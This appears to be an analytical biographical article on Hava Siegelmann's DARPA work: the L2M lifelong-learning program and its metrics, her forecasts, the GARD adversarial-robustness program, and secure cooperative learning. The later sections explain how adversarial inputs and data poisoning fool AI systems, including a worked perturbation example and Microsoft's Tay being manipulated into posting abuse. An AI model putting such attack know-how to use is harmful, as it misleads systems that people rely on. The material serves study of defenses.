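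The most influential change was to replay internal patterns instead of whole images. When the network processes a photograph, its lower layers turn the pixels into a pattern of activity that the upper layers classify. The new method generates only that pattern, much as a person can remember a face without recreating the image on the retina. The old network then labels the pattern with a probability for every class, for instance 60% cat and 40% dog. The upper layers train on these labelled patterns along with patterns from new photographs.

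On the 100 scrambled-digit tasks, the new method combined with SI reached an average accuracy of 90.4%. An earlier study reported about 82% for SI alone and about 70% for a version of EWC. That study also reached about 95% by combining SI with context-dependent gating, but this required telling the network which scrambling it faced. On class-incremental CIFAR-100, the new method with SI scored 34.4%, where guessing would give 1%. Networks trained with EWC, SI, Learning without Forgetting or standard generative replay all forgot severely. A network trained on all the data so far did much better than the new method.

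The CIFAR-100 result also depended on earlier training. The researchers first trained the lower layers on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs, and then froze them, so only the upper layers learned continually. The comparison was fair because every method had the same advantage. The researchers acknowledged that the frozen layers probably make it harder to learn unfamiliar kinds of images.

In 2020 this was the best result on the benchmark for a method that stored no old data. Methods that start from networks trained on much larger image collections have since scored far higher, largely because such networks need to change less. Many researchers have also moved from small image benchmarks to language models. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of work from 2020 to early 2026, covers continual learning in language model training, from pre-training to alignment.

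### The L2M program

DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) announced L2M that March as a four-year program. One part would build complete learning systems, and the other would study how animals learn and whether machines could use the same principles. The systems had to keep learning within limits they could not override. Siegelmann's standard example was a driverless car that gets better on icy roads each time it drives on them.

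She said the program called for "a new computing paradigm", because computers since Alan Turing's time had run prewritten programs that couldn't adapt as they ran. In her slides *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, Siegelmann (2018) linked this to her earlier theory, writing that Turing machines change their output in response to input, while super-Turing machines change their program. In her theorems, super-Turing means something different. A universal Turing machine can also rewrite a program stored on its tape, and a learning algorithm is an ordinary program that changes stored numbers. One team called its system the Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture, or STELLAR, but the system trained a neural network with standard algorithms, which a Turing machine can also run.

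DARPA named research teams for L2M in May 2018 and had 30 groups under contract or grant by March 2019. Its announcements give no dollar figure, but Siegelmann described the program as one of the agency's largest in money and people. According to DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018), a group at the University of California, Irvine studied how two brain regions, the hippocampus and the cortex, divide the work of memory. A Tufts group studied regeneration in animals such as salamanders, hoping to build robots that can change their own structure.

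A group at the University of Southern California built a robotic limb driven by tendons. DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) reported that the limb learned a walking task after five minutes of random movement and could recover when something disturbed its balance.

Siegelmann insisted that the teams collaborate, which UMass Amherst called a different atmosphere from the usual one at DARPA. The joint publications suggest that they did. One paper, by Dhireesha Kudithipudi and colleagues, had 43 authors from 25 institutions, and Kudithipudi thanked L2M for making their discussions possible. They described biological mechanisms that could help machines learn, including replay during sleep, the growth of new neurons, and synapses that vary in how easily they change. They also wrote that biological synapses can hold their strength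 over long periods with a precision of at most four or five bits, whereas the real-valued weights in Siegelmann's super-Turing theorem have unlimited precision.

### How well the L2M systems learned

By the end of the program, the teams had combined their work into five systems, each in its own simulated world. Baker and colleagues, including the evaluators and team members, scored all five the same way. Each system learned several tasks in sequence, and between learning periods the evaluators tested it on tasks from the whole set.

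Performance maintenance is the average change in a system's score on a task after the system first learns it, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer compares the system's scores on a task it hasn't learned yet, before and after it learns another task. Backward transfer does the same for a task it already knows. For example, if learning task B lowers the score on task A from 80 to 60, backward transfer is 60/80, or 0.75. Relative performance and sample efficiency compare the system with a "single-task expert", a system trained on only one task. Values above 1 count as success for every measure except performance maintenance.

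| Team and simulated task | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania: finding objects in homes | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne: recognizing vehicles and traffic signs | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| HRL Laboratories: driving | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
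| Argonne National Laboratory: exploring an open world | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SRI International: StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |

The last three rows are for runs in which each task came in one long block. All five systems transferred skills to new tasks, and four did at least slightly better than the single-task experts. But three had negative averages for performance maintenance, which measures forgetting, the problem L2M set out to solve. The losses for HRL and Argonne were small compared with the variation between runs. HRL's average of −0.24, for instance, had a standard deviation of 5.73, so it is practically the same as no change. SRI's average of −3.05 had a standard deviation of only 1.76, which is stronger evidence of forgetting.

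The Pennsylvania system shows the clearest progress. An early version that rewarded the system for exploring had a performance maintenance score of −60.1. The team replaced that version with one designed to prevent forgetting, which raised the score to −14.0, and further tuning raised it to 4.4. The team's systems still learned each task less well than a system trained only on that task.

HRL found that when the system alternated between short periods on different tasks, strong protection of earlier learning preserved skills it had only half learned. Cutting the protection to a tenth raised performance maintenance from −2.73 to 0.26, but sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23. In separate work on replay at HRL, Pilly (2019) reported that the error on old tasks rose by 134% without replay and by less than 2% with it.

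HRL and SRI each used only three tasks with two variants, which is a small number for testing lifelong learning. The large values for forward transfer can also mislead, since a ratio can be high simply because the starting score was close to zero. Baker and colleagues tried to measure how quickly a system recovers a lost skill, but could not find a satisfactory formula.

In 2020 Siegelmann said L2M had achieved "major success in creating systems capable of learning and improving in real time". That description is fair for small sets of simulated tasks. Two years later, she and her co-authors on the biology paper wrote that lifelong learning "remains to a large extent unsolved". *Lifelong Learning Machines*, a tutorial at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, described "a substantial gap" between artificial and biological networks.

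### Time-aware AI and other later work

After Siegelmann returned to Massachusetts, her BINDS Lab won a DARPA grant on time-aware machine intelligence. The lab announced it in an undated news item, probably from late 2020 or 2021. DARPA's September 2020 call for proposals, *Time-Aware Machine Intelligence (TAMI)*, limited each award to $1 million over 18 months, but the size of the lab's grant is unclear.

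The program addressed knowledge that goes out of date. A network may recognize a particular car by its dents and rust, which change as the car ages, but the network's weights don't record how long such knowledge stays valid. DARPA wanted networks that learn how long knowledge stays valid along with the task and give outdated knowledge less influence, which could keep them useful for longer without retraining. This complements L2M's work on forgetting, because a system that learns for years also has to identify which old knowledge to stop using.

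In the seminar abstract *Lifelong Learning AI via neuro inspired solutions*, Siegelmann (2022) presented awareness of time as a way to make adaptive systems small and robust. *Time Aware Intelligence for Efficient and Resilient Control*, a doctoral thesis at UMass Amherst, applies a similar idea to controllers such as those that move robots. One of its algorithms combines controllers that make decisions at different speeds, and another plans several actions at each decision. Both need far fewer decisions than usual without losing performance. Siegelmann has published on the same question with her student Devdhar Patel. The thesis's results are more about efficient control than about keeping old skills.

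Siegelmann also co-wrote *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024), a perspective article on groups of lifelong-learning AI systems that share what they learn.

### Was it a new type of AI?

Siegelmann's UMass Amherst profile credits her with advanced learning capabilities achieved "through a new type of artificial intelligence: lifelong learning", and the same phrase appears in the biography for a talk she gave in Abu Dhabi in March 2022. In the abstract of that talk, *Intelligence Autonomy via Lifelong Learning AI*, Siegelmann (2022) wrote that such learning had until recently "been found exclusively in nature". In 2020, she said that L2M "demonstrated actual learning – something never done before".

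The history doesn't support these claims. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and by 1991 Lorien Pratt and others were studying transfer between tasks in neural networks. Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell wrote about lifelong learning for robots in 1995. *Lifelong Learning of Spatiotemporal Representations With Dual-Memory Recurrent Self-Organization* cites them for the point that robots need to keep acquiring and refining knowledge, the problem L2M later addressed. Mark Ring published work on continual learning in 1997.

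The more recent methods didn't start with L2M either. EWC, SI and the form of generative replay that van de Ven and colleagues built on all date from 2017 or earlier, before DARPA named the L2M teams. Siegelmann turned a scattered research topic into a large program, brought biologists into it, and had the teams develop shared measures of success. According to the lab's news page, an article in *Nature* included her as "the founder" of lifelong learning machines, a description that is accurate for the program but not for the field.

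The university also says that L2M "inaugurated 'third-wave AI'", DARPA's term for systems that adapt to their context. Whether it did depends on what counts as the start of a wave, but L2M's systems never became the dominant kind of AI.

### The 2020 forecast

In 2019 Siegelmann predicted that fixed methods would "quickly give way to systems capable of learning in the field". In June 2020 UMass Amherst reported her as saying that within five years, AI systems would mainly be L2M systems or include L2M components.

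The forecast's deadline was June 2025, and its main part was wrong. The leading language models still run with fixed weights, and researchers treat this as normal. *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, is about agents that learn from feedback after deployment while their weights stay frozen, so the lessons must be stored outside the network. Its tests included Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Some advertising and recommendation systems update their weights continually, but that practice is older than L2M.

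The part about "L2M components" is harder to judge because Siegelmann didn't specify which components she meant. Developers often mix old data into new training to reduce forgetting, but this form of replay predates the program. L2M's ideas have had a clearer influence on research. For instance, *Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning* (2025) presents a robot controller that keeps learning to walk in new conditions, and compares the controller with the features of lifelong learning that Kudithipudi and colleagues listed. But this influence on research is far from showing that most AI systems contain something from L2M.

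Siegelmann was right that fixed systems would have trouble with new situations. But developers mostly responded by putting new information in the prompt and releasing retrained models, which solved enough of the problem to make learning in use less urgent.

Changing the weights of a deployed model also has a drawback that her forecast didn't consider. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback is losing certification, ahead of computing time. Safety reviews, benchmark results and integration tests all apply to one exact set of weights, so an operator who changes the weights can no longer rely on them. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file, although one of the eight steps in its argument is still open. Siegelmann had listed "safety and monitoring" among the core capabilities of an L2M system in 2018, but Baker and colleagues'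 five measures did not include it.

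## Robustness to deception, and her views on AI safety and regulation

Siegelmann argued that lifelong learning would make AI safer as well as more capable. In 2020 she told Federal News Network that L2M was about solving "the safety issue", which she attributed to systems that stop learning once they are in use. GARD, her other main DARPA program, dealt with deliberate attempts to fool AI systems.

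### Deception attacks

A deception attack, which researchers usually call an adversarial attack, is an input or training example that someone has deliberately altered to make an AI system err. Bruce Draper, who ran GARD after Siegelmann, gave a well-known example in *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast from the Open Source Initiative. Researchers added a little noise to a picture of a panda, and an image recognition system labeled it a gibbon.

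Robustness to deception means that a system keeps giving correct answers under such attacks. This is much harder than coping with random noise. Suppose a system multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results, and answers "panda" if the total is positive. If every pixel value changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can instead add 0.01 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtract 0.01 from the rest. Every change then increases the total, which rises by 100.

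DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), excluded general robustness to noise because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. Ordinary changes in the environment, such as fog or a new road layout, also differ from attacks because nobody chooses them to exploit a system's weak points.

Robustness to deception is separate from alignment, which is whether a system pursues the aims its makers intend. A driverless car with the right aims can still misread a doctored sign, and one that nobody can fool may still prioritize speed over its passengers' lives. Draper made a similar distinction about GARD, which studied how an adversary can break an AI system. He left questions about systems that work as advertised to regulators and policy experts.

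### GARD under Siegelmann

DARPA announced GARD in February 2019 with Siegelmann as its manager. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she said that developers had "rushed ahead" with machine learning while paying little attention to its vulnerabilities. DARPA's program page, *GARD*, lists three aims: to build a theory that identifies the vulnerabilities of machine learning systems, to characterize the properties that make them more robust, and to encourage effective defenses.

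Most existing defenses worked only against particular attacks. The call for proposals described a more general method, adversarial training, as promising. This method trains a network on altered examples until the network answers them correctly. It protects against any sufficiently small alteration, whichever algorithm produced it, but the developer has to decide in advance how to measure "small". A network trained to ignore a tiny change to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes a large change to a few pixels.

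Siegelmann's program, GARD, was to test defenses against whole classes of threats. Some attackers would know every weight in the network, others could only submit inputs and see the answers, and others would know almost nothing about it. The work was planned to take four years, starting with single sensors such as one camera and ending with combinations of sound and video. Text was optional, so GARD did not focus mainly on language models, which later became the most widely used kind of system.

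The call defined two scores for a defense:

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P},\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

Here $N$ is the system's accuracy without an attack, and $P$ is its accuracy under attack with no defense. $B$ is its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, and $M$ is its accuracy under attack with the new one. The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) is the ratio of that recovery to the existing defense's. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, and the existing defense raises it to 30% and the new one to 70%, the new defense has a DFOM of 0.75 and a DIBD of 3.

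By the final phase, DARPA wanted a DFOM above 0.95 for images, sound and video, and a DIBD above 3 for images and above 100 for sound and video. The target of 100 is strange because a defense can hardly recover more than all of the lost accuracy, so it can be a hundred times better than the existing defense only if the existing one recovers less than 1%. Neither the program page nor the agency's 2021 progress announcement gives scores against these targets.

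### Later managers, tools and findings

Siegelmann conceived GARD but ran little of the research. Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, said on the podcast that another manager had just started the project and "had to leave DARPA unexpectedly". He took over shortly before the work began. He did not name his predecessor, but the call for proposals listed Siegelmann as the technical contact. Bidders were told to plan for a December 2019 start, so her term may have been some months shorter than the four years UMass Amherst gives.

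About 15 organizations took part, most of them universities. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team, and Intel demonstrated the problem with a T-shirt whose pattern confuses image recognition. When DARPA (2021) released GARD's tools to the public, Draper said he wanted to follow cryptography's example, where open attempts to break a system have helped improve it.

The main tools serve different users. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which predates GARD, gives developers a library of attacks and defenses. Armory is a test bed where evaluators can run a defense against known attacks and then vary the conditions. GARD also released APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detection against printed patterns placed in real scenes. Another release, a collection from Google of defenses already known to be broken, lets researchers practice finding out how a defense that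 looks sound can fail.

According to DARPA, the program found that developers often believed a defense would work against a range of attacks, only to discover that it failed when an attack changed slightly. By 2023, Draper thought the practice of defending and evaluating AI systems had improved, but theory had fallen behind. Cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, and he said there was no equivalent for AI. He also said that more robust systems are somewhat less accurate, and that he did not expect anyone to find a single defense that would be "perfect forever".

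This falls well short of what Siegelmann wanted in 2019, when she said that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived". Her program's call for proposals was already more cautious, citing theoretical research suggesting that attacks on deep networks are inevitable. GARD contributed more to testing defenses than to guaranteeing robustness.

GARD wound down in fiscal 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for it that year and nothing for the next. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which spreads AI technology through the department. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, called GARD's defenses "state-of-the-art", which is a modest standard because most defenses in the field fail.

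GARD's research excluded attacks on military systems. DARPA took these up in a later program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which it announced in March 2025. SABER is meant to build a team that attacks the military's own AI-controlled ground and air vehicles to find their weaknesses. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, and DARPA's *SABER* page describes the risks in operations as "largely unknown". Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February 2026.

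### Cooperative Secure Learning

GARD also did not cover the theft of private data. Siegelmann's Cooperative Secure Learning program (CSL) dealt with the related problem of how organizations can train an AI system together without sharing their data. For instance, several hospitals might want a shared diagnostic system but be unable to exchange patient records.

In one standard method, each hospital trains the system on its own records and sends only the changes to the weights. Each pair of hospitals also agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its changes and the other subtracts. When a coordinator adds up everything it receives, the random numbers cancel, leaving a total that is enough to update the shared system but doesn't reveal what any one hospital contributed.

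### Does learning in use make AI safer?

Siegelmann argues that AI systems stop learning once they are in use, so they fail when they encounter cases outside their training. In her view, a system that keeps learning during use is safer because it can adapt to such cases.

The claim that systems are frozen is true of the weights in most systems, but a system with fixed weights can still respond to new information. A car, for example, can slow down when its sensors detect fog. That the world presents new cases is also hard to dispute. Siegelmann wrote in a 2022 seminar abstract, listed on World Wide's *DARPA* page, that datasets "cannot cover all possible real-world situations".

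The next step in her argument is weaker. In 2020 she told UMass Amherst that "the AI fails when it encounters conditions outside its training", and pointed to crashes of self-driving cars. But trained networks often cope with unfamiliar inputs, and a crash does not show that fixed weights were the cause. In 2022 she wrote only that frozen systems are "likely to fail", which is easier to defend, though how likely depends on how much the new conditions differ from those in training.

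Even if frozen systems do fail, a learning system is safer only if it learns the right lesson in time. Siegelmann's example of the car on icy roads shows how hard that can be. A car braking from speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures the road's grip. At 50 km/h, that is about 14 meters on a dry road with a grip of 0.7 and about 98 meters on ice with a grip of 0.1. If a car has never met ice and starts to brake 20 meters before a crossing, it will slide through, whatever it learns on the way.

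Her argument works better for later encounters with a danger. A car's wheels slip slightly many times before it has an accident, so it can learn about ice from small, harmless errors. It gets no such practice with other dangers, such as a child running into the road.

A car can also handle ice without changing any weights. A fixed program can estimate $\mu$ from wheel slip and put the new value into the formula. Antilock brakes have long used fixed rules to respond to slippery roads. A manufacturer can collect data from all its cars, retrain the software, test it, and send the update even to cars that have never driven on ice. If each car learned only from its own experience, it would have to make the same mistakes as every other car. Cars could avoid this by sharing what they learn, which Siegelmann and her co-authors proposed for AI systems in 2024.

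Catastrophic forgetting is another risk, since learning to drive on ice could make the car worse at driving on dry roads. L2M's simulated driving system had results that varied widely between runs, and the worst runs matter more for safety than the average.

A car that learns in use is also hard to certify, because it soon differs from the one that testers approved. When the Federal News Network interviewer asked about the safety of autonomous weapons and whether anyone can audit their decisions, Siegelmann answered by describing GARD. This answers only part of the question, because a system can resist every attack and still make decisions that nobody can explain.

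L2M offered a better approach, since its systems had to learn within limits they could not override. For example, engineers could certify a car's maximum speed on ice once and let the car learn freely below it. But such limits cover only the dangers that engineers foresee, and Siegelmann argues that systems need to learn in use to handle dangers that engineers didn't foresee.

Learning in use also makes a system more vulnerable to data poisoning, a deception attack that corrupts the data it learns from. An attacker has to corrupt a frozen system's training data before release, but a system that keeps learning remains exposed for as long as it runs. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that adapted to its conversations, within a day of launch because users had manipulated it into posting racist abuse.

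GARD dealt with this only in part. Its call for proposals covered data poisoning, but each team could choose to work on altered inputs instead. At the launch, DARPA said the program would also try to address machine learning that adapts "during its lifetime". DARPA reported no results on this in its 2021 announcement or on the program page.

Learning can also help the defender. Siegelmann compared the defenses she was seeking to the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. GARD's call listed adaptive defenses among its interests for the same reason, but it also warned that resemblance to biology is no evidence of robustness. A defense that learns from attacks still needs a way to tell real attacks from ones staged to mislead it.

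Siegelmann acknowledged in 2020 that active learning is "very hard" for a machine and that there was "still much to be done". In her 2022 abstract, she again argued for learning in use but did not discuss certification or poisoning. Her argument is a good reason to want systems that adapt, but it does not show that they are safer overall.

### Ethics and regulation

Siegelmann has said much less in public about how governments should control AI. According to the BINDS Lab news page, she gave an invited talk on AI and the need for regulation to European politicians at the Vienna Congress. The item is undated, but the page runs roughly from newest to oldest and lists it above an item about papers accepted for a 2025 conference, so the talk was probably in late 2024 or later. The notice shows that she sees a need for regulation, but it does not mention any law or rule she supports.

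She has also served on the IEEE Task Force on Ethical and Social Implications of Computational Intelligence and on the program committee for a 2021 IEEE symposium on ethical AI. UMass Amherst and ORNL both describe her as a leader in raising awareness of AI ethics. These roles show her interest in the subject but not her position on any disputed question.

Some of her recent appearances were for wider audiences. AIhub's *How to benefit from AI without losing your human self* (2024) is a conversation between her and Tayo Obafemi-Ajayi of Missouri State University. Authority Magazine published an interview with her, "Beyond Turing's Army", in August 2026.

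Siegelmann described two dangers in her statements on GARD's launch, her 2020 interview with Federal News Network and her 2022 seminar abstract: AI systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions, and people can fool them. She did not mention human extinction or the loss of human control over AI in any of these sources. Neither they nor her call for regulation shows what she thinks about those larger risks.
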